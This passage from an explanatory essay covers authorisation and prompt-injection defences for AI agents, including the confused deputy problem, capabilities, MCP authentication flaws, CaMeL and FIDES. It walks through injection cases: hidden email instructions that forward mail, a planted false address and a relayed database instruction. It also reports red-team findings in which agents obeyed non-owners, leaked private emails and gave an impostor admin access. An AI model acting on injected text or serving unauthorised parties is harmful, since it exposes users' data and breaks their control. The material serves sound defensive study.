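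Meng and colleagues tested enforcement with a task very similar to the one above, in which the agent had to comment "we are working on it" on a GitLab issue. They assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and ran 12 scripts that tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or add the attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but the policy forbade all these actions, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that use permitted ones.

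The permissions in this test were also broader than the minimal policy for issue 745. The model selected policies that allow reading and writing GitLab issues, so a hijacked agent could post on the wrong issue or copy text from a confidential issue into a public one. ceLLMate does not check the content of permitted comments.

ceLLMate depends on cooperation from websites. Someone has to write each sitemap and keep it up to date. The researchers wrote GitLab's by hand, and it covers 51 operations. A mistake or omission in the sitemap leaves the user with no more protection than before. ceLLMate also doesn't cover WebSockets, a separate channel that many sites use for live updates.

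The leak through Claude Code's list of supposedly harmless commands showed that shell commands have a similar semantic gap. Wei and Xiong want policies to describe effects instead, such as which data leaves and who receives it. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe what each tool can read, send and change. A monitor could compare these with the policy before allowing a call. If a contract leaves out an effect, the monitor may allow a forbidden call. A tool update can also make a correct contract wrong without changing the tool's name or arguments.

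### Judging whether a policy is right

Zhou and Zhang distinguish whether a policy expresses what the user authorised from whether the system enforces it. Software can check enforcement if it has accurate descriptions of the tools and a suitable policy language. For example, it could detect that a policy allowing one summary to go to Alice had turned into a credential for sending any mail. It can't check in the same way whether the user meant Alice, because the only record of the user's intention is a sentence in ordinary language.

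The user's request often leaves out the rules that matter. Some coding agents have an automatic mode in which a language model approves actions in place of the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested these permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. Stronger models and additional context did not consistently help.

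The main reason for the unauthorised actions was missing information. Of the 143, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. When the researchers reran the tasks with the rules stated explicitly, none of the three agents even proposed an unauthorised action. A user could get much of this benefit by adding a sentence about what the agent must leave alone, but she would have to think of those limits in advance.

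A more cautious policy-writing model would grant less unnecessary access but would also block more useful work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites the same kind of result as evidence that authority does not vary along a single scale from strict to permissive.

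One partial answer is to test policies by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the permissions that a software project's instruction files request for coding agents. Its system removes one permission at a time, reruns the task, and checks whether the result still passes the project's functional tests. If it does, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

This gives "necessary" a measurable meaning, but only for tasks that come with good tests. If either of two permissions would be enough, the task still succeeds after removing either one, so both look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them. And even when a permission is necessary, the user might rather abandon the task than grant it, for example if it would let the agent send confidential records to an outside service.

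ceLLMate makes the question easier by giving the model a menu. Two researchers could agree on the correct policies for each test task because there were only a few to choose from, which made it possible to count the model's mistakes. A menu can't express every limit a user might want, as the broad permissions for GitLab issues showed, but it is much easier to check than a policy that a model has written from scratch.

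An organisation can also write its most important rules by hand. Progent supports standing policies that take priority over any that a model generates, so Nadia's employer could forbid mail to outside addresses and let the model generate the rest. If the model misread her request and gave the assistant access to issue 754 instead of 745, a hijacked assistant could tamper with the wrong issue but still could not email a customer's messages to an outside address.

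## Whose authority does an agent use when it acts for someone?

When Nadia's assistant sends a message, it uses her authority, even if a stranger's email prompted it. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. The established remedies can limit what the agent can do with Nadia's authority, but they can't make it use that authority for her purposes.

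### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, because it collected statistics about the programming language in a file there called STAT.

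The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Banning output to other directories would have blocked legitimate uses, and checking for the name BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission over SYSX. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. Its programmers intended it to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using.

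A hijacked email assistant repeats the accident step by step:

1. Nadia gives the assistant access to her mailbox, as Tymshare gave the compiler access to SYSX.
2. A stranger who cannot read her mail sends her an email. Its hidden text names the messages he wants and an address to send them to.
3. The assistant opens the email while working for Nadia, and the model outputs tool calls to find and forward those messages.
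4. The harness makes the calls with Nadia's credentials.
5. The mail server confirms that Nadia may read and send the messages, and it sends them.

Surapani and colleagues also describe prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content borrows a user's authority. The comparison is weakest at the third step. The compiler's user was entitled to name an output file, and the compiler treated what he typed only as a file name. In Nadia's case, the model can treat the stranger's text as a request, even though he is not entitled to ask her assistant for anything.

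Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a command that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and the user's. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then fail. The method became awkward when some programs needed more than two authorities, but it could work for the compiler because a programmer knew which authority each line of code should use. An assistant's model would have to choose based on the text it reads, and the stranger's email could lead it to choose Nadia's authority.

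### Authority that travels with the reference

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves when the right person walks up. On the Unix operating system, a program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system decides whether to open it. Once Nadia has logged her assistant in, it can reach her messages in much the same way, just by naming them.

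Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, so typing its name would have no effect.

Nadia could use the same method by selecting one customer's thread and issue 745 when she makes her request. The assistant would then receive one capability to read the thread and another to edit the issue. A stranger's email could mention her other messages, but it could not give the assistant a capability to open them. Software could also choose the capabilities based on her request, but this would have the difficulties already described for task-derived permissions.

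Capabilities can also be temporary. Miller and colleagues describe a forwarder, an object that passes requests on to the real one. If Nadia gives the assistant a forwarder for the thread, she can switch it off when the task ends, and any sub-agent that received it from the assistant loses access too.

But Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a program will avoid the confused deputy problem. A program can hold separate permissions and still try each one until one works. To be safe, it has to keep track of what each permission is for. A compiler can do this by storing the permission for the statistics file in one variable and the permission for the user's file in another, so that nothing the user types will swap them.

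An agent's model chooses which capability to use by reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. Suppose outsiders can read issue 745, and a message in the customer's confidential thread tells the assistant to copy the whole conversation into the issue for completeness. The assistant needs to read the thread and write to the issue to post its summary, and those two capabilities are enough to publish the thread. A developer could label the write capability "for summaries only", but the model may ignore the label if it is just text in the prompt.

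Wei and Xiong prove what a check outside the model can guarantee. Before the task begins, a trusted component issues a signed grant containing a set *C* of permitted effects, such as disclosing a particular summary to Alice. The effect contract for each tool call *c* gives the set κ(*c*) of everything the call could do. The monitor permits the call only if

κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

Any effect of a permitted call belongs to κ(*c*), and therefore to *C*, whatever the model has read. An attacker who writes a document that the model reads can't add to *C* because they can't forge the signature on the grant.

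A document can still influence choices that the grant leaves open. If the grant covers only Alice and a receipt says to copy Bob, the monitor blocks the message to Bob. If the grant covers both, the receipt can determine who gets the summary. Even a grant that fixes every recipient and value leaves open the order of the actions and how often the agent repeats them. The proof assumes that every effect passes through a monitor and that no contract leaves out an effect. Wei and Xiong have not measured how often a deployed system would meet those conditions.

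### Borrowed credentials and separate identities

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to let it use its owner's passwords and logins. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent installed on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. When an agent uses its owner's credentials, services can't easily distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's, and anyone who steals a credential can use it without the agent.

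In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes how credentials were stored across a fleet of nine agents at a healthcare technology company where he is an executive. One agent's shell configuration file contained 12 keys for outside services. Another agent kept its credentials in a file that every process on the machine could read.

The company's new design puts the keys in a separate program, a proxy. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, as the thief did with Cline's publishing credential. However, the attacker can still make the agent send any request that the proxy accepts, because the proxy doesn't establish whose wishes a request serves.

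A company can also give the agent its own identity, with a separate account and permissions. The logs then show which actions the agent took, and an administrator can disable its account without locking Nadia out of hers. Official work on standards for agent identity has begun.

Giving the agent its own identity can recreate Hardy's problem if several people share the agent. Suppose the company's assistant can read every project, and a colleague who has no access to Nadia's project asks it for her customer's emails. If the mail server checks only the assistant's permissions, the colleague gets the emails. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant has its own authority while acting for someone who has less.

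The server therefore needs to know which agent is calling and which person it is acting for. Surapani et al. propose recording the whole chain of principals behind a tool call, from the user and the organisation that runs the agent to the main agent and any sub-agents. The colleague's request would then fail because he lacks access, even though the assistant has it. The chain must come from the harness or another trusted component, since a hijacked model could name the wrong person.

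### Tokens that can only shrink

OAuth partly solves the problem of borrowed credentials, because the app never receives the user's password. But a user can grant a narrow permission and the agent can still receive a token for sending any mail, as in the earlier example of the summary for Alice. The mail service then checks only that the token is valid, so nothing enforces the original restriction.

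A better token would contain its restrictions and let each holder add more. Macaroons, a kind of token that predates language-model agents, work this way. An assistant with a token for reading a project's issues could add the condition "issue 745 only" before passing the token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent could add an expiry time but could not remove the earlier condition.

If *C*₀ is the set of effects in the original grant and each agent passes on a narrower grant, then

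*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀,

so no sub-agent can end up with more authority than the user gave the first agent. This holds however long the chain is, provided that every service checks the conditions. Wei and Xiong report that cA2A, a system that adds narrowing credentials to a protocol for communication between agents, checked 5,400 generated chains. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Wei and Xiong think the missing piece is a common vocabulary for the restrictions, because a service can't enforce a condition that it can't interpret.

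### Two agents and one purchase

Narrowing permissions limits each agent separately, which is not enough when several agents share an allowance. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to buy one monitor for at most $400. To save time, the assistant sends two sub-agents to different shops and gives each a token for one purchase of up to $400. Neither token exceeds what Nadia allowed, but each sub-agent buys a monitor, so Nadia receives two and a bill of up to $800.

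Nobody attacked the system, and both tokens were valid. The mistake was to copy an allowance that the sub-agents should have shared. Giving each a $200 limit would keep the total within $400, but then neither could buy a $350 monitor.

Wei and Xiong's solution is a shared ledger. Before buying anything, a sub-agent has to reserve part of the task's budget, and the ledger grants the reservation only if

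reserved + completed ≤ *B*

would still hold afterwards. Here the budget *B* is one purchase.

| Event | Reserved | Completed | Ledger's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | 0 | 0 | |
| The first sub-agent asks to buy | 1 | 0 | Grants the reservation |
| The second sub-agent asks to buy | 1 | 0 | Refuses, because the total would be 2 |
| The first shop confirms the order | 0 | 1 | Records the purchase |
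| The second sub-agent asks again | 0 | 1 | Refuses |

The ledger must check the budget and make the reservation in one step. Otherwise both sub-agents could check at the same time, find the budget unused, and go ahead. A second ledger entry of the same kind would keep the total cost below $400.

Network failures can cause a similar error with only one agent. If the first shop takes the order but its reply gets lost, the sub-agent may try again and buy a second monitor. To prevent this, the sub-agent attaches the same identification number to both attempts so the shop can recognise the repeat. If the shop doesn't support this, the ledger should count the purchase as complete until someone finds out what happened.

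The budget also has to apply across tasks, because an attacker who can split a goal into *n* tasks, each with a new budget *B*, can use up to *nB* in total. Wei and Xiong therefore suggest keeping a running total for each principal across all tasks. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and name the lack of limits on such combined effects as one of the main gaps.

Purchases are relatively easy to count because they are all of the same kind, but different permissions can also combine. For example, one sub-agent can read customer mail, another can post in public, and the two can exchange messages. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence one another and reviewing their permissions together. His method overestimates the danger by design, because it treats every communication channel as a possible influence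 in both directions. It can identify combinations worth investigating, but it doesn't show that any of them would cause harm.

### Who can call an MCP server?

These schemes assume that a service checks who is calling it, but many MCP servers do not. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied as a working MCP server should.

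| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so the first row does not mean that 41% of servers were leaking valuable data. But one was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Such a server lets every caller use the company's own access to its data.

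They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. To understand the most common flaw, it helps to know how a program gets an OAuth token:

1. The program registers with the server and gives a return address.
2. The user's browser opens a page where she logs in and approves the request.
3. The server sends a short-lived code to the return address.
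4. The program exchanges the code for a token.

On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register any return address without identifying themselves. An attacker could register his own address and send Nadia a link to the genuine approval page. If she approved, the server would send the code to him, and he could exchange it for a token to use her account. On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show the return address, so she would have had little chance of noticing that it was his.

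Another common flaw, found on 81 servers, was letting the program skip a protection called PKCE or use a weak version of it. With PKCE, the program creates a one-time secret at the start and reveals it only when exchanging the code, so a stolen code is useless without the secret.

Many MCP servers also pass requests on to another service. A server for the note-taking app Notion, for example, gets its own token from Notion so that it can act for the user there. One database-management server stored the address where it would send the user's authorization code in data that passed through the user's browser, and did not check whether anyone had altered it. An attacker could substitute his own address and receive the victim's code. The server was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it used its role in the victim's login to serve the attacker.

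The 119 servers were not a random sample. All allowed automatic registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers did, so the study can't show how common registration flaws are among the rest. Zhou and colleagues also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. OAuth was already hard to implement correctly before agents arrived. In an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite, 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

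The protocol's short history explains some of the poor results. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and OAuth was added only in March 2025. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) still lacked OAuth. The earlier study's figure was about 70%, but the two scans selected servers differently, so the increase doesn't establish that security got worse. The August scan also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication.

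### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

An agent can also fail to check who is giving it orders. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up OpenClaw agents with email, file storage, shell access and accounts on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

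The two Claude agents carried out most tasks a non-owner requested, including listing, creating and transferring files, even when the tasks didn't benefit their owner. A researcher told a Kimi agent called Ash that he urgently needed information about recent emails. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones.

Small changes in wording could determine whether an agent leaked private information. One agent refused when a researcher asked directly for a social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent provided it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details.

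Identity checks would have prevented some of the failures. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In a channel where they had already talked, Ash detected that the permanent user number was different and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. It deleted its memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrative access. Storing Chris's permanent user number in the agent's instructions would have made this impersonation harder.

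The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages even though it could reach the files. Two agents dismissed an email from a man who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost his Discord account to an impostor. They were right, but they confirmed it by asking that same Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer.

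Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents lacking a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect, and what it owes to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken most recently. This explanation fits the cases, but the researchers didn't test it by adding such a model and repeating the attacks.

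The study also does not report failure rates, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They gave the agents unusually broad access, with no restrictions on tools. A monitor that checked each request against the requester's rights could have blocked the file commands and the release of the emails, even if the model had agreed to both.

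### Valid requests that serve the wrong purpose

Suppose Nadia's company fixes all of this. The mail server now verifies that the assistant is calling, that it is acting for Nadia, and that its token allows messages to colleagues. The assistant can still send the customer's thread to the wrong colleague, even when every check works correctly.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and a token establishes what that person has allowed, but neither shows that the action serves the purpose for which she allowed it. Miller and colleagues made the same point about the compiler, which was authorized to write to BILL but did so for the wrong purpose. In their capability system, a programmer could fix the purpose of each key in advance, but Nadia uses an agent partly because she doesn't want to specify each step.

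Wei and Xiong argue that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI". Their proof supports this claim for the limits on what an agent can do, which hold even if the model is hijacked or misaligned. Within those limits, the result still depends on whether the model understands what Nadia wants and tries to do it.

Nadia can leave fewer decisions to the model by making the grant more specific. For the monitor purchase, she could set a maximum price, then a list of approved shops, and then the exact product. Each addition limits the harm a hijacked or mistaken agent can do, but Nadia has to do more of the shopping herself.

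## Can an agent keep instructions apart from data?

A language model can't reliably keep instructions apart from data, but an agent can if software outside the model keeps untrusted text away from the part that chooses the actions. Agents built this way have stopped every prompt injection in some standard tests, but they also left many ordinary tasks unfinished. They have the most trouble when the user wants the agent to act on what a document says. Separating instructions from data also doesn't help the agent tell whether a claim in the document is true.

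### Two boundaries that work

Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add a command of his own, which the database will run. Programmers prevent this with prepared statements. The program sends the database the command with a placeholder for the name, then sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command by then, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a name to look up. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

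Processors have a similar protection. A program's memory holds both its instructions and the data it is working on, and an attacker can sometimes insert machine instructions disguised as data. Under a rule called write-or-execute, a program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. A no-execute bit marks data regions, and the processor will not run anything stored in them.

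Both protections are reliable because a component outside the attacker's control distinguishes commands from data and enforces that distinction every time. A language model has no such component. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on a model for this to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time. Training a model to rank instructions by source makes it fail less often, but an attacker can keep trying.

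David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent of the prepared statement. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. He therefore thinks organisations should limit the damage an injection can do, and if they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do the job without a language model.

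He also recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, once Nadia's assistant had read a customer's email, it could do only what the customer could, so it could no longer update her tracker. To be safe and useful, the assistant needs one part that reads the email and another that acts.

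### CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed a dual-LLM pattern that divides the work between two models. A privileged model chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. This protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still use the untrusted text to corrupt the information that the quarantined model returns.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of information came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

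1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
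4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but unlike the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler, they don't give access to anything. CaMeL uses them for information flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s that labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where data with each label may go.

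The privileged model writes the plan before the untrusted text is opened, so the text can't add steps to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) points out that the text can still influence which of the planned steps run. If Nadia's plan marks an issue as urgent when a customer reports a crash, anyone can get an issue marked urgent by reporting a crash. But the report can't make the assistant forward her mail, because the plan has no step for that.

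### A changed address

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's general chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-step plan for a nearly identical task. An attacker posts in the channel that Bob has a new address, which actually belongs to the attacker.

| Step in the plan | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the messages in the channel | The messages, including the false address | Untrusted |
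| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | The attacker's address | Untrusted, inherited from the messages |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | The interpreter refuses | The text is trusted, but the recipient is not |

The attack on the quarantined model succeeded completely. The dual-LLM pattern alone would have sent the message, since the plan was what Nadia wanted and only the address was wrong. The policy, which requires a trusted recipient, blocked the message.

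The policy would also have stopped the message if Bob had posted his real address, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. A better plan would get the address from the company directory, which the policy could treat as trusted.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, can find this kind of problem before the plan runs. It translates the plan into a simplified model of every path the plan could take, and a checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which can revise the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The simplified model allows a loop to stop or continue at any point, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

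### FIDES

CaMeL has to write its plan in advance, while most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps this step-by-step loop and adds labels to it.

Each label has two parts. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

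*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

the people who may read both. If Nadia and Sam may read a customer's thread, and Nadia and her manager may read a budget, only Nadia may read a summary of the two.

FIDES uses these labels in two basic policies. The first allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Developers can relax the first policy for part of an action, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

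In an ordinary loop, the first email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the first policy would block nearly everything afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the main model. The model receives only a variable name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the hidden text says. Suppose Nadia asks for a calendar entry if any of her three latest emails requests a meeting. The main model can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, so it receives only a single bit. If the answer is yes, the main model has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

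This flexibility is useful when an agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan must cover many possible situations. In one version, plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. FIDES can decide as it goes, but it loses permissions if it reads untrusted text to do so. Microsoft (2026) has included FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

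### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared several GPT-4o agents on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The table shows the number of successful injections in tests with attacks and the percentage of tasks completed in tests without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
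| Undefended | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with label checks completed 50%. Hiding untrusted text helped, since an ordinary loop with the same checks completed only 42%. But it did not help in the travel setting, where the policies allowed many tools to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

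Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, which is hard to accept when FIDES failed half the tasks. Some of the loss was due to the model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without label checks came within 6.3% of the undefended agent. Current models are much more capable than o1 and would probably handle the variables better, but they still could not complete the tasks that the policies forbid.

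The zeros in the table also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with label checks, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection. The cases they removed across all the agents included blocked attacks that AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successes, Slack messages that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed some text but not what the agent did. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but a stranger's email could still make the quarantined model give Nadia an empty summary.

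CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all of AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, about half as many as the paper's competing system. CaMeL's developers might have configured it better, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

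### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect data only while the system tracks them, and they can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could search a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address.

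The database agent and the coordinator, the first two agents to handle the planted instruction, treated it as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending the request and the untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the request. They also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Ordinary test attacks rarely exploited the gap, although an attack designed for it worked. These tests used no label policies, so the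 protection came entirely from fixing the plans in advance.

Information can also leak through the choices a program makes. Garby and colleagues describe a classic example that gets past CaMeL's tracking. Suppose the balance of a bank account is secret, and a plan contains these lines:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
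```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the change to `rich`. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it under the influence of a secret, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns something about the balance from whether the email arrives, even though the message doesn't contain the balance.

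A stranger could not normally use an email to put these lines in the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. The gap matters more if the privileged model is faulty or misaligned, since it could write such a plan without an attacker. FIDES allows leaks of this kind. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would in effect stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after it had read a secret.

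Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that also tracks influence through choices, and proved its guarantee with the proof checker Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both because the agent's plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as trusted.

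### Labels that spread and exceptions to them

That kind of override exists because labels tend to spread. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used to produce an answer, so the answer has to inherit the labels of everything the model read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's context can quickly become too restricted to be useful. If Nadia's assistant reads one confidential budget and one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards is labeled both confidential and untrusted, even an unrelated reminder about lunch. Hiding text in variables delays this only until the main model has to read some of that text.

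A practical system therefore needs authorised exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which lets restricted information out. Nadia could endorse the address Bob posted in the channel, and her manager could declassify a budget figure so a customer can see it. Each exception removes some protection, so it matters who grants it and whether they understand what they are approving.

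FIDES lets a policy make some exceptions automatically. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker no room to write instructions, so the policy can allow the agent to act on it even if it came from untrusted text. But a one-bit answer can still cause harm. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation, and a false "yes" could lead the agent to publish confidential data. A policy should therefore consider an answer's length, what the answer decides, and whether the source has the authority to decide it.

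In Garby and colleagues' system, the model writes the exceptions into its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't request one. An overly permissive model could still grant too many. An exception that lets the assistant trust a piece of data doesn't lift the restrictions on confidential data. If the assistant endorsed Bob's address, it could send him the meeting time but still couldn't send him the budget.

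### When the document contains the task

Keeping instructions apart from data limits an agent most when the user wants it to follow instructions in a document. In many AgentDojo banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks most of these tasks because the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on what the agent finds in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

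*AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks, some of which include helpful instructions from third parties. Almost all the defences were either insecure or blocked too much useful work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL allowed no successful attacks but completed no tasks with any model. Because it completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks is not evidence of good security. *AutoDojo* did not repeat the test because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each setting, so better policies might have let it complete some tasks.

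Web browsers solved a related problem. A web page often loads code from other companies while the user is reading it, and the browser has to run this code without giving it full control. Christodorescu and colleagues list four of the protections:

- Content Security Policy specifies which outside scripts a page may load.
- The same-origin policy limits which page data an outside script can read.
- Sandboxed frames isolate content from third parties.
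- Subresource Integrity checks that a script hasn't changed since the developer approved it.

An agent that finds a useful instruction in a file is like a browser that finds a script. Browsers run scripts with limited authority, and agents could do the same with such instructions instead of always refusing them.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why separating instructions from data is harder for agents than for browsers. A browser usually loads a script from an explicit address over a secure connection, so it knows the source, but a model has no equally reliable way to tell where an instruction in its context came from. The browser can also isolate a script, while no one can firmly partition a model's context. Finally, a website's owner decides in advance which code to include, whereas Nadia may give her assistant a vague request because she expects it to find the details.

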